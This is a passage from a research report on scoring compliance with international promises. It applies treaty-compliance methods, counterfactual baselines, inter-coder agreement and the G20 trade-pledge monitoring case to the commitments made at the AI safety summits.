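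For a promise about conduct, an output alone could earn at most 0 before the deadline and −1 afterwards. Suppose ten governments promise to have frontier models tested before release. Two years later, all ten have institutes, but only four have tested a model before its release. A coder who accepts an institute as full compliance reports 100%. Under the rule with separate columns, four governments earn +1 and six earn 0, for a score of 70%. Once the deadline passes, the six fall to −1 and the score drops to 40%, even though no government has changed its conduct.

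The drop is deliberate, because the period in which an institute could count as a work in progress has ended. If a coder has reason to think some of the six governments are testing confidentially, it would be fairer to list them as "not observed" and give the score as a range. With two such governments, the range would be 40% to 60%.

The choice of date is partly arbitrary. The human rights study suggests five years for institutions that have to change other people's behaviour, but developers may release many generations of models in that time. Two years seems reasonable when governments promise something that they or their institutes can do themselves, such as running tests or sharing results, but promises to change what developers do may need longer. The coder should use the deadline in the text if there is one, and should announce the date with the scoring rule, before anyone knows which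 governments' scores it will lower.

Relaunching an institution should not extend the period. In December 2025, the network's members committed to "re-double their shared focus" on measurement and evaluation. If a coder started a new two-year period at that announcement, outputs alone could earn credit until December 2027, more than three and a half years after Seoul. The G20 precedent is stricter here too, because later promises that "reaffirm" the fossil fuel promise keep its original timetable.

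## What would have happened without the promise

A real change in conduct may follow a promise without being caused by it. Suppose a parliament passes a law in March that makes testing frontier models before release compulsory from September, and in June the government promises to have the same tests done. When the tests begin on time, a coder will find changed conduct and full compliance, but the law would have led to the same tests without the promise.

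To find out whether a promise had an effect, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the promise, which nobody can observe. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how to estimate this baseline for treaties, and most of their arguments also apply to declarations.

### The shallow-promise argument

A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use this story to explain why high compliance with treaties may be less impressive than it looks. Their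 argument has five steps:

1. Governments choose their agreements, as orchestras choose their pieces. They rarely spend much time negotiating agreements that they expect to break again and again.
2. Existing agreements are therefore not a random sample of possible ones, and high compliance with them does not show that governments would comply with harder ones.
3. The difficulty of an agreement depends on its depth, which is how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it.
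4. In deeper agreements, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so governments need a stronger threat of punishment to keep each other in line.
5. Most regulatory treaties have good compliance and little enforcement. The likely reason is that most of them are shallow.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. Threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods if the other country cheats is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5%. Even a threat to suspend it forever could not protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

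The evidence for the fifth step comes mainly from arms control and environmental agreements. An interim agreement in the 1970s froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels. The United States had none under construction at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. The agreement's successor would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, when trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made violations easier to punish.

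Some of the evidence Downs and colleagues present doesn't fit their argument well. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without strong enforcement, including a 40% cut in the strategic warheads they covered. They reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but their reply shows how much the argument depends on what we assume would have happened without the treaties.

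### The managerial reply

Downs and colleagues were criticising what they call the managerial school, whose best-known members were Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Its members argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately, but fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions change. They recommend clearer dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They argue that punishment is costly, hard to aim at the right country, and may damage cooperation on other subjects.

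Chayes and Chayes also argued that governments discover and revise their interests while negotiating, so what a government intends when it signs may be a result of the talks. This was their answer to the charge that governments only sign what they already intend to do. If they are right, a researcher who uses intentions at signing as the baseline will miss part of the effect.

Downs and colleagues accept some of this. They do not object to shallow agreements as such, and they concede that new ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they give examples where transparency was not enough. From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers routinely discharged far more oil than the rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required special ballast tanks and could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention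 cost an operator about $20,000 a day.

The first three steps of the shallow-promise argument apply easily to AI declarations, which governments and companies can word as they like and sign without ratification. The fourth step applies to only some declarations. Developers that agree on a common format for incident reports have little reason to cheat, since each benefits from using the same format as the others, but a developer that holds back a dangerous model while its rivals release theirs has a strong reason to cheat. Several companies have weakened their pledges to pause, as we would expect from the argument.

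### Whether agreements constrain or screen

Downs and colleagues showed that compliance rates could mislead, but they did not measure by how much. Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein tried to measure this for one promise, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and it commits a government not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports and interest.

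Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined up to 133 countries over about thirty years. Controlling for economic conditions and past policy, she estimated that a country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87% chance of imposing restrictions, compared with 69% for an otherwise similar country that had. The difference depended on how long ago a country last had restrictions, peaking at about 27 points after two years and almost disappearing after six. Simmons concluded that the promise constrained governments because breaking it would damage their reputation with investors and traders.

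*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) draws a different conclusion from the same data. Signatories imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%, and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. But much of the change happened before signature. Beginning about four years before countries signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF had encouraged countries to remove their restrictions first and only then urged them to sign. On this account, Article VIII mostly screened countries, admitting those already willing to comply.

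Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. A researcher can control for measured differences between the two groups, such as economic growth, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a government's private enthusiasm for open markets. Her statistical model therefore estimates both who signs and who restricts payments, and allows the unmeasured influences on the two decisions to be related. She found that the unmeasured factors that led governments to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After correcting for this, she estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country removed them, and by almost nothing after that.

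Simmons replied with a co-author. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, make three main points:

- A treaty can screen and constrain at once. Governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign, but having signed may still hold them back later, when conditions change and breaking the promise becomes tempting.
- Good behaviour before signature may be an effect of the treaty, if governments remove restrictions because they plan to sign.
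- Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from other choices, especially how each model handles time. In their rerun of von Stein's model, the correction for unmeasured selection lowered the first-year effect only from 14 points to 10.

They then matched countries that signed with similar countries that did not. To capture political will, they also compared the countries on openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They estimated an effect of 24 points in the year after signature, close to Simmons's original peak, but the margin of error was wide, from 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody measured.

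Both sides of the exchange find some effect soon after a country removes its restrictions, and both put it well below the raw gap of 50 points between signatories and non-signatories, but the exchange does not settle its size. Even these limited findings required three decades of data on a binding promise with a clear test of compliance, and no AI declaration offers anything comparable.

AI declarations may not screen signatories very well either. Article VIII could because the IMF generally didn't let countries sign while they still had restrictions. But companies could join the Seoul commitments without showing that they had even a draft safety framework, so outsiders could learn less from a signature about what a company would do.

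### Earlier and accidental compliance in Toronto

The Toronto coders do not estimate baselines, but their manual has several rules about promises that governments would have kept anyway. The Global Governance Program writes that compliance requires "conscious new or altered effort" after the summit. In the same paragraph, it says a government could still be complying if it fulfils a commitment by chance, because the coder does not have to show strict causality.

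Action taken before the summit generally doesn't count. But a government earns full marks if it had already done everything the commitment requires and does not reverse it. The manual treats this as a conscious decision not to retreat, equivalent to new action. The exception is meant for promises where nothing more remains to be done, such as ratifying a treaty. A budget announced shortly before the summit can also count if most of the money will be spent afterwards.

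Suppose three governments promise at a summit to ratify a treaty on AI. The first had already ratified it two years earlier. The second ratifies it because of the summit. The third also ratifies it during the year, but only because of a coalition agreement signed before the summit. Under the manual's rules, all three can earn +1, although the promise changed only the second government's conduct.

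These grades are reasonable if compliance means only that conduct matches the text. It would be strange to fail the first government for acting early. But on that definition, the requirement of conscious new effort is unnecessary. If the program keeps the requirement, it should not give full marks for accidental compliance, and it should ask for evidence that the first government considered reversing its policy, since governments usually leave policies in place without deciding to.

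The rules can also favour latecomers. If governments promise to introduce new safety tests, a government that set up a thorough programme before the summit may get a lower grade than one that starts a modest programme afterwards, because the first could still have done more. This is fair if the text promises additional tests, but the grade is then a poor measure of which country tests its models better.

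Elsewhere, the manual says more clearly that coders cannot assume a summit commitment fully caused compliant behaviour without detailed process-tracing (reconstructing a decision step by step). Yet it also gives an action more weight when there is evidence of a causal link. It would be simpler to drop the requirement of new effort, grade only how well the action matches the text, and record separately when the action began and what evidence connects it to the promise.

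### The Oslo-Potsdam formula

Around 2000, researchers in Oslo and Potsdam developed a way to put the baseline into the score itself. They designed it for environmental agreements, such as those on air pollution in Europe:

effectiveness = (actual − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

*Actual* is the result observed with the agreement in place, and *baseline* is the estimated result without it. *Optimum* is the best result the parties could have achieved by cooperating perfectly. It takes costs into account, so the optimal level of a pollutant may be above zero.

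Suppose that countries would have emitted 100 units of a pollutant without an agreement, that the optimum is 40, and that they emit 70. The score is (70 − 100) ÷ (40 − 100) = 0.5, which means the agreement achieved half of the possible improvement. A score of 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative score means it made things worse. If the baseline already equals the optimum, the formula gives no score, because there was nothing to improve.

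Oran Young, a political scientist whose work Downs and colleagues associate with the managerial school, objected that both the baseline and the optimum are very hard to estimate. Estimating the baseline means imagining a history without the agreement, in which technology, prices and politics might also have developed differently. The optimum depends on costs and benefits that the parties dispute and that change as knowledge improves. Modest errors in either can change the score a lot. In the example, the score falls to 33% if the true baseline is 85, and rises to 67% if the baseline is 100 but the optimum is 55.

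The formula's defenders answer that anyone who says an agreement worked is already assuming a baseline, so it is better to state it. This argument is more persuasive for the baseline than for the optimum, because one can say that an agreement helped without knowing the best possible result. Downs and colleagues first defined depth by the benefits of perfect cooperation, but found these so hard to identify that they preferred to measure the departure from the baseline. They suggested two crude baselines, the situation when the parties signed and a continuation of the earlier trend.

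### The frameworks promised at Seoul

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so by December 2025, a raw score of 60%. Three of the twelve had published theirs before the summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments were announced. If the optimum is for all twenty to have a framework, and only those three would have had one without the promise, the adjusted score is (12 − 3) ÷ (20 − 3) = 9 ÷ 17, or 53%.

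The trend gives a much lower result. The first three frameworks appeared within eight months. At that rate, about seven more would have appeared by December 2025, making ten in total. The adjusted score would be (12 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 20%.

| Assumption about what would have happened without the promise | Frameworks anyway | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| No company would have had one | 0 | 60% |
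| Only the three companies that already had one | 3 | 53% |
| New frameworks at the rate before the summit | 10 | 20% |
| All twelve companies would have published anyway | 12 | 0% |

The raw score equals the adjusted score with a baseline of zero, which is wrong here because three frameworks already existed. The trend is also weak evidence because it rests on three documents, one each from three of the leading developers, which had more reason than most signatories to write a framework early. The true baseline could easily be anywhere from three to ten, which would put the score anywhere from 53% down to 20%.

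Even the count of three is open to dispute. Google DeepMind may have published its framework when it did because the summit was approaching, much as Simmons and Hopkins suggest that countries removed restrictions because they planned to sign Article VIII. Counting that framework as an effect of the promise lowers the baseline to two and raises the score to 56%. The UK government also added more companies to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. If one of them already had a framework when it agreed to the commitments, its signature can hardly have caused that framework.

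The optimum is also lenient, because any published framework counts as complete success, even one whose thresholds never affect a release. A researcher studying whether conduct became safer would need a different measure for all three terms, such as the share of risky releases that companies delayed, but nobody has published those figures.

### Evidence for a baseline

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI published a draft. Four companies are unlikely to have chosen the same ten days by coincidence, so the deadline, or the summit that began that day, probably affected when they published. It is less clear whether they would have published later anyway.

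The effect of the Seoul summit promise may have shrunk over time, because California's Senate Bill 53, which passed in September 2025, would have pushed some companies to write a framework even without the summit. A researcher should choose a date for the comparison before calculating the score, because a promise that brought a framework forward by a year had an effect in February 2025 but may show none by 2026.

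Drafts and internal documents can help show why a company acted. A complete draft from early 2024 would suggest the company was going to publish anyway. A budget request from that autumn that cites the Paris deadline would suggest the opposite, particularly if managers had rejected an earlier request. A reference to Seoul in the published framework is weaker evidence, since a company can cite a promise it would have kept regardless. Interviews have a similar problem because officials and executives have an interest in saying their promises mattered. Outsiders rarely see internal documents, but an assessor embedded in a company could ask for them.

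Another approach is to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Z.ai signed in Seoul and Alibaba Cloud, another Chinese developer, did not, but neither had a framework by June 2026. This pair gives no sign that signing had an effect, but one pair is weak evidence, and the companies may differ in other ways that matter. The comparison could also understate the commitments' effect if they made frameworks an industry norm, because companies that never signed would then publish them too.

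It can be hard to find governments to compare with the signatories. So many endorsed the New Delhi declaration that few countries with large AI industries remain outside it. The United States and Britain could serve as a comparison for the Paris statement, which they refused to sign. But they refused partly because they disagreed with its approach to AI, and that disagreement would have affected their later policies anyway. A difference between them and the signatories could therefore reflect the disagreement rather than the statement, as in von Stein's drug trial.

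A researcher can sometimes reduce this problem by comparing policies a government promised to strengthen with similar ones it didn't. If the government strengthened three promised AI policies and left three similar ones alone, its general enthusiasm for regulation would not explain the difference. It may still have promised only what it had already planned, so the researcher would need to check its budgets and legislative programme from before the summit.

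## How much the score depends on the scorer and the rule

Two scorers can read the same promise and evidence and still disagree about whether a government kept its word. If they disagree often, the score depends as much on the scorer as on what the government did. Researchers usually check for this by having two people score the same cases separately and comparing the results.

### Agreement beyond chance

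The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the coders agree, but it can be high even when they are careless. Suppose two coders grade the same 100 promises, each marks 80 as kept, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had graded at random in those proportions, both would have marked a promise as kept 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and as broken 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% by chance.

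Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. By a common but arbitrary convention, 0.375 is only "fair".

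The two coders agreed that 70 promises were kept and 10 were broken, and they disagreed on the other 20. Each coder marked 20 promises as broken, but only 10 of these were the same, so the grades are a poor guide to which promises governments broke. If each coder had marked only half the promises as kept, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

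The problem matters for G7 scores because most of the grades are high. In the final report on the Apulia promise about AI at work, seven members scored +1 and France scored 0. Suppose a second coder also gave seven members +1 but gave the 0 to Italy. Both coders would report an average of 94%, but they would agree on only six of the eight members, or 75%. Agreement expected by chance is 78%, so kappa would be −0.14. Eight grades are too few for a reliable kappa, but two coders can still report the same average and disagree about which member fell short.

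Few compliance projects publish enough to calculate kappa. The study of the White House commitments comes close by reporting that its two coders agreed on 76% of 480 marks. About half of the final marks were passes. If each coder also passed about half, chance agreement was about 50% and kappa about 0.5. Researchers who compare election pledges publish the percentage of agreement for both finding and grading pledges. The AI Safety Index keeps its experts' individual grades confidential.

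The table of contents of the Global Governance Program's manual lists chapters on scoring, report writing and interpretation, but has no entry for agreement between coders. The Toronto compliance tables give one final grade per member. The group could measure agreement with little extra work by asking a second volunteer to grade a sample of members without seeing the first grades. A weighted kappa would suit the three-point scale because it penalises a disagreement between +1 and −1 more than one between +1 and 0.

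A high kappa shows only that coders apply a rule in the same way. Two coders who both count meetings as compliance will agree almost perfectly. If both work from evidence that somebody else assembled, they will also both miss whatever that person left out.

### Language models as coders

A language model can also act as a coder if the rule is written out in enough detail. *Measuring Industrial Policy*, by the economists Juhász, Lane and colleagues, describes a codebook for a related task, in which human annotators decide whether short descriptions of economic policies show an intention to pursue industrial policy. The codebook begins with a working definition of intention and takes the annotators through the decision in steps. A model could follow instructions like these for thousands of texts in many languages, which would reduce the Toronto coders' reliance on Google Translate.

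Raw agreement is a particularly bad test of a model. A program that answered "kept" every time would agree with the coders in the first example on 80% of promises, but its kappa would be zero, because chance agreement would also be 80%. If a model gives the same grades when run twice, it is consistent, but the grades could still be wrong. A better test is to have two people grade a sample independently and check whether the model agrees with each of them about as well as they agree with each other.

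The sample should consist of promises that nobody had graded when the developer trained the model. Toronto's reports have been online for years, so a model may reproduce a published grade from memory instead of judging the evidence. The researcher should also test the model separately on finding evidence and on grading supplied evidence, since it could be good at one and bad at the other.

Even a model that passes these tests can repeat the same mistake throughout the data. If it reads "support" too generously, it will do so for every government and every year, and the average will be wrong by the same amount each time. With a group of volunteers, some mistakes cancel out in the average because different people make different ones. A researcher can partly guard against a single model's bias by using several models and publishing the cases on which they disagree.

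### One trade pledge and two monitors

The coders discussed so far shared a rule. Coders who use different rules can reach opposite verdicts without making any mistakes, as happened with a trade pledge the G20 made during the financial crisis. In November 2008 its leaders promised that for 12 months they would "refrain from raising new barriers to investment or to trade in goods and services". They also promised to impose no new export restrictions and not to stimulate exports in ways that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. They later renewed the pledge, which lasted until 2018.

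The pledge is precise for a summit declaration, since on an ordinary reading a single new tariff breaks it. In April 2009 the leaders asked the WTO and other international bodies to report publicly on whether governments were keeping it. The WTO covered trade, while the OECD and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, covered investment. Independent analysts set up Global Trade Alert to monitor the same governments. They had investigated 425 state initiatives by the time Global Trade Alert published *Broken promises* (2009).

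In September 2009 the official monitors found that G20 governments had "refrained from extensive use of restrictive trade and investment measures". Global Trade Alert, however, counted 121 harmful measures since the previous November and concluded that a G20 government had broken the pledge every three days. Lowy Institute's *Protectionism* quotes both verdicts. UN News' *UN report warns G20 bloc against slipping towards protectionist trade policies* (2009) reports that UNCTAD saw no descent into "high-intensity protectionism" on investment.

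In a joint statement published by UNCTAD, the official monitors acknowledged "policy slippage" by governments, including higher tariffs and two members' decisions to bring back export subsidies for farm products. But UNCTAD's *Joint Summary on G20 Trade and Investment Measures*, which covers the period to mid-May 2010, concluded that governments had "largely resisted" pressure for restrictions.

The official monitors asked whether the crisis had set off a wave of protectionism, while Global Trade Alert asked whether governments had broken their promise. Global Trade Alert's question is closer to the text, because the leaders promised to refrain from new barriers, not just from using them extensively.

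The monitors also counted different things. *WTO Trade Monitoring Ten Years on* (Pedersen, Diakantoni and colleagues, 2018) describes the official method, and *Mend It, Don't End It* (Evenett, Akman and colleagues) presents Global Trade Alert's data. WTO staff wrote the first and critics of the official reports wrote the second, so neither account is neutral.

| | WTO reports on the G20 | Global Trade Alert |
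|---|---|---|
| What counts | Mainly new restrictions on imports and exports | Any measure that favours domestic firms over foreign rivals |
| Subsidies | In a separate category, often incomplete; dropped in 2017 | Counted; over 3,200 of 6,842 distortions involve state aid |
| New anti-dumping investigations | Restrictive until 2017, then listed separately | Counted |
| Role of governments | Supply information and check the entries | Analysts compile the entries, about 93% of them from official sources |
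| Earlier totals | Not updated | Revised as new information arrives |

Most of the difference in the totals seems to come from the definitions. In 2014, on the economics site VoxEU, Global Trade Alert's analysts reported 44% more G20 protectionism than the WTO on the closest like-for-like comparison. Their worldwide total, which included all types of measure, was three times the WTO's. If both ratios held for the same governments, Global Trade Alert would list 300 measures for every 100 on the WTO's list. Of the extra 200, 44 would be measures that fit the WTO's definition but that it had not recorded, and 156 would come from Global Trade Alert's broader definition.

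The definition chosen also affects how much trade appears to be harmed. Evenett and colleagues estimate that by March 2018 over 80% of G20 goods exports competed with rivals helped by some distortion introduced since the pledge. Excluding export-related measures, such as tax incentives for exporters, lowers the share to 30%. But the leaders had promised to avoid only those export incentives that broke WTO rules, and Evenett and colleagues acknowledge that the legality of many incentives is disputed. The larger figure therefore counts many incentives that the leaders may never have promised to avoid.

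Pedersen and colleagues report that new import restrictions covered only 1.2% to 1.4% of world imports each year from 2011 to 2015. Neither this figure nor the 80% is a rate of compliance. Theirs counts one year's new measures by all WTO members, whereas the 80% counts everything still in force after nearly a decade.

Governments had some influence over the official definitions. At first the WTO counted new anti-dumping investigations as restrictions. These investigations can lead to duties on imports sold unfairly cheaply, and some members objected that such duties are a permitted response to a distorted market. Pedersen and colleagues note that how firmly a government objected depended largely on whether it was opening the investigations or was their target. The WTO secretariat also had to leave out some subsidies it had found because governments disputed them.

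The objection about anti-dumping has some merit as a matter of trade law. It is weaker as a reading of the pledge, because the leaders limited the part about stimulating exports to measures that break WTO rules but did not limit the part about new barriers in the same way. Pedersen and colleagues explain that judging measures by their discriminatory intent would be "controversial" at the WTO, which depends on its members' cooperation. Because members cooperate, the secretariat also gets replies and corrections that outsiders may not. The official monitors' reports are not always reassuring. UNCTAD's *Joint Summary on G20 Trade and Investment Measures* (2025), for example, refers to "more widespread protectionism".

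University researchers also scored the pledge, and their scores were closer to Global Trade Alert's. When G8 leaders repeated the pledge, the G8 Research Group's *2009 Interim Compliance Report* (2010) gave eight of nine members −1 and Japan +1. The report gives the average as +0.67, but those grades average −0.78, or 11%. *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation* (2012), from the Moscow university HSE, gives the G20 a score of −0.35, or about 33%.

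The student coders could reach these low grades from the same facts the official monitors used. In the G20 Research Group's *2011 Cannes G20 Final Compliance Report* (2012), they took their definition of a barrier from the WTO, cited the official reports on investment, and gave Argentina −1 to reflect its "dominant non-compliant policies". The two groups could agree on what Argentina had done and differ only on how much of it the pledge allowed.

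Scoring parts of a sentence separately can also change the result. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network, lists Toronto's score for the 2008 promise against protectionism as −20%. Toronto's percentages cannot be negative, so this is probably a raw score of −0.20, which converts to 40%. The Initiative also lists 90% for refraining from new export restrictions, a commitment from the same year. The descriptions suggest that the two figures cover different parts of one sentence. If so, whether the leaders mostly kept or mostly broke their promise depends on which part a coder chose.

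Global Trade Alert's analysts also compared the G20 with the ten largest trading nations outside the G20 and the EU, which had made no such pledge. In 2013 they reported on VoxEU that the G20 had done worse on every measure except its use of less visible forms of protection. This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't prove that the pledge did nothing, because G20 governments had bigger budgets for subsidies and might have raised even more barriers without the pledge.

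### Three AI clauses under four rules

The same exercise is possible for AI declarations. Three clauses are suitable: the Seoul ministers' aim on risk thresholds, a Bletchley promise about national policies, and a promise from New Delhi that begins "we will work to". The four rules are:

- **Counting actions.** The clause earns +1 if some signatories took any public joint step on its subject.
- **Verb tests.** It earns +1 if the signatories did the least that the verb requires, as set out earlier for "cooperate" and "work towards".
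- **Observed change.** It earns +1 if the conduct described in the clause changed in the promised direction.
- **Change beyond a baseline.** It earns +1 if the evidence shows that the steps depended on the declaration, and −1 if they would have happened anyway.

A grade of 0 means the evidence satisfies only part of the rule, or satisfies it for only some signatories. The grades cover the record up to early December 2026. They are for the signatories jointly, because public documents seldom show what each government contributed.

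The statement from the AI Seoul Summit records that ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the capabilities that could pose such risks, but developing proposals before the Paris summit was only an "ambition". The host UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, was firmer, saying that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". A coder who worked from the press release would be grading a stricter promise than the ministers made.

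In November 2024 the network of AI safety institutes issued a joint statement on assessing risks. All ten of its members were among the 28 signatories in Seoul. The trust and safety paragraph of the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) commends the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, but proposes no thresholds. The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the summit, not to adopt them there, so this omission doesn't show that they failed.

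GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* quotes the Bletchley clause on "building respective risk-based policies". The signatories also said they would collaborate "as appropriate" and counted safety-testing tools among these policies. Several governments then founded safety institutes, and the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test. The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier systems, entered into force in August 2024. In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed Biden's executive order on AI, though a White House task force has since given developers until the end of 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

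In New Delhi, the countries at the AI Impact Summit promised to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) reports that five months later, in July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva and its scientific panel on AI released an assessment for world leaders. Both could plausibly foster shared understanding. But the dialogue and the panel stem from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN adopted in September 2024, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. The countries at the Paris summit had also already reaffirmed their commitment to set them up.

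| Clause | Counting actions | Verb tests | Observed change | Change beyond a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: identify risk thresholds | +1 | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Bletchley: build risk-based policies and collaborate | +1 | 0 | 0 | Cannot be judged |
| New Delhi: work to foster shared understanding | +1 | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | −1 |

The Seoul clause passes the counting rule because the institutes' statement is about assessing AI risks. To pass the verb test, the ministers would have needed to work with outsiders specifically on thresholds, and they may have done so in meetings that left no public record. The frameworks that companies published around the time of the Paris summit do contain thresholds, but those frameworks fall under a separate promise that the companies made. Without evidence of what the ministers did, a coder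 can't tell whether their conduct changed or why.

Bletchley scored zero on the verb test and on observed change for different reasons. On the verb test, the three institutes that led the joint test clearly gave their partners something useful, but the joint test provides no comparable evidence for most of the other signatories, including China. On observed change, policies moved in both directions, with new rules in Europe and a repeal in the United States. A coder who stopped before the announcement about auditors would have had less to weigh against the repeal.

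A baseline for Bletchley is even harder to set. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Biden had signed his order two days before the summit opened, so neither can be an effect of the declaration. The joint testing is more likely to be one because it grew out of the summits, but the institutes might have worked together without that clause.

The New Delhi clause has the widest range of scores, from +1 to −1. The counting rule gives it +1 because the Dialogue and the panel's assessment are joint steps on the right subject. Attending the Dialogue would not satisfy the verb test, which requires a signatory to take a step of its own, and nobody has measured whether governments understand each other better than they did in February. The baseline rule gives the clause −1 because governments had agreed on both steps about 17 months before the summit.

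Another coder might add the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026, since both had endorsed the New Delhi text. That would change two of the four grades. The verb test would rise to 0, because two signatories had taken a step of their own, and the −1 would become "cannot be judged", because there is no public evidence of whether New Delhi influenced the talks.

The three clauses average 100% under the counting rule. The average is 50% under the verb tests and under observed change, and 0% under the baseline rule, but each of these last three averages is based on only one clause. If the coder followed Toronto's practice of giving −1 when a search finds nothing, the average would fall to 17% under both the verb tests and observed change, and stay at 0% under the baseline rule.

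Grading each signatory separately would change even the 100% score. For the Seoul clause, the ten members of the network would earn +1 for the joint statement. If a coder found nothing for the other 18 and gave them −1, the score would be 36%.

### Trackers of government promises

No independent project appears to have published grades for what governments promised across the AI summits. The Toronto groups cover the G7, the G20 and the BRICS countries, and the Seoul Commitment Tracker covers only companies.

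*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the summits' progress against an earlier memo's recommendations rather than grading each government's promises. It finds that the series still relies on agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. This probably makes tracking harder. The WTO's secretariat could write to every member twice a year listing the measures it wanted to know about, but the AI summits have no permanent office to do the same.

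The closest thing to a tracker is a plan by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 150 partners. After the New Delhi summit, it promised in *Building Momentum* to track past and future summit commitments and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". In July 2026 it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which will begin to track actions from international summits and will open to the public in spring 2027 (Partnership on AI, 2026). An annual report is meant to turn the hub's records into an independent assessment.

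The method so far is to invite organisations to describe their own work. Partnership on AI asks them for their actions, progress and outcomes, and plans to add summit outcomes and international commitments later. Separating actions from outcomes is a good start, provided contributors don't list a new programme as an outcome. But participants choose what to submit, much as they do in the OECD's reporting framework, and a government that submits nothing may not appear in the record at all.

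The July announcement does not explain how the staff will decide which sentences in a declaration are commitments, what scale they will use, or how they will treat missing evidence. Partners are also helping to pay for the work, and some are early contributors to the hub. If the annual report includes grades, readers will need the rule behind each one. It would also help if two people graded every promise separately and Partnership on AI published both sets.
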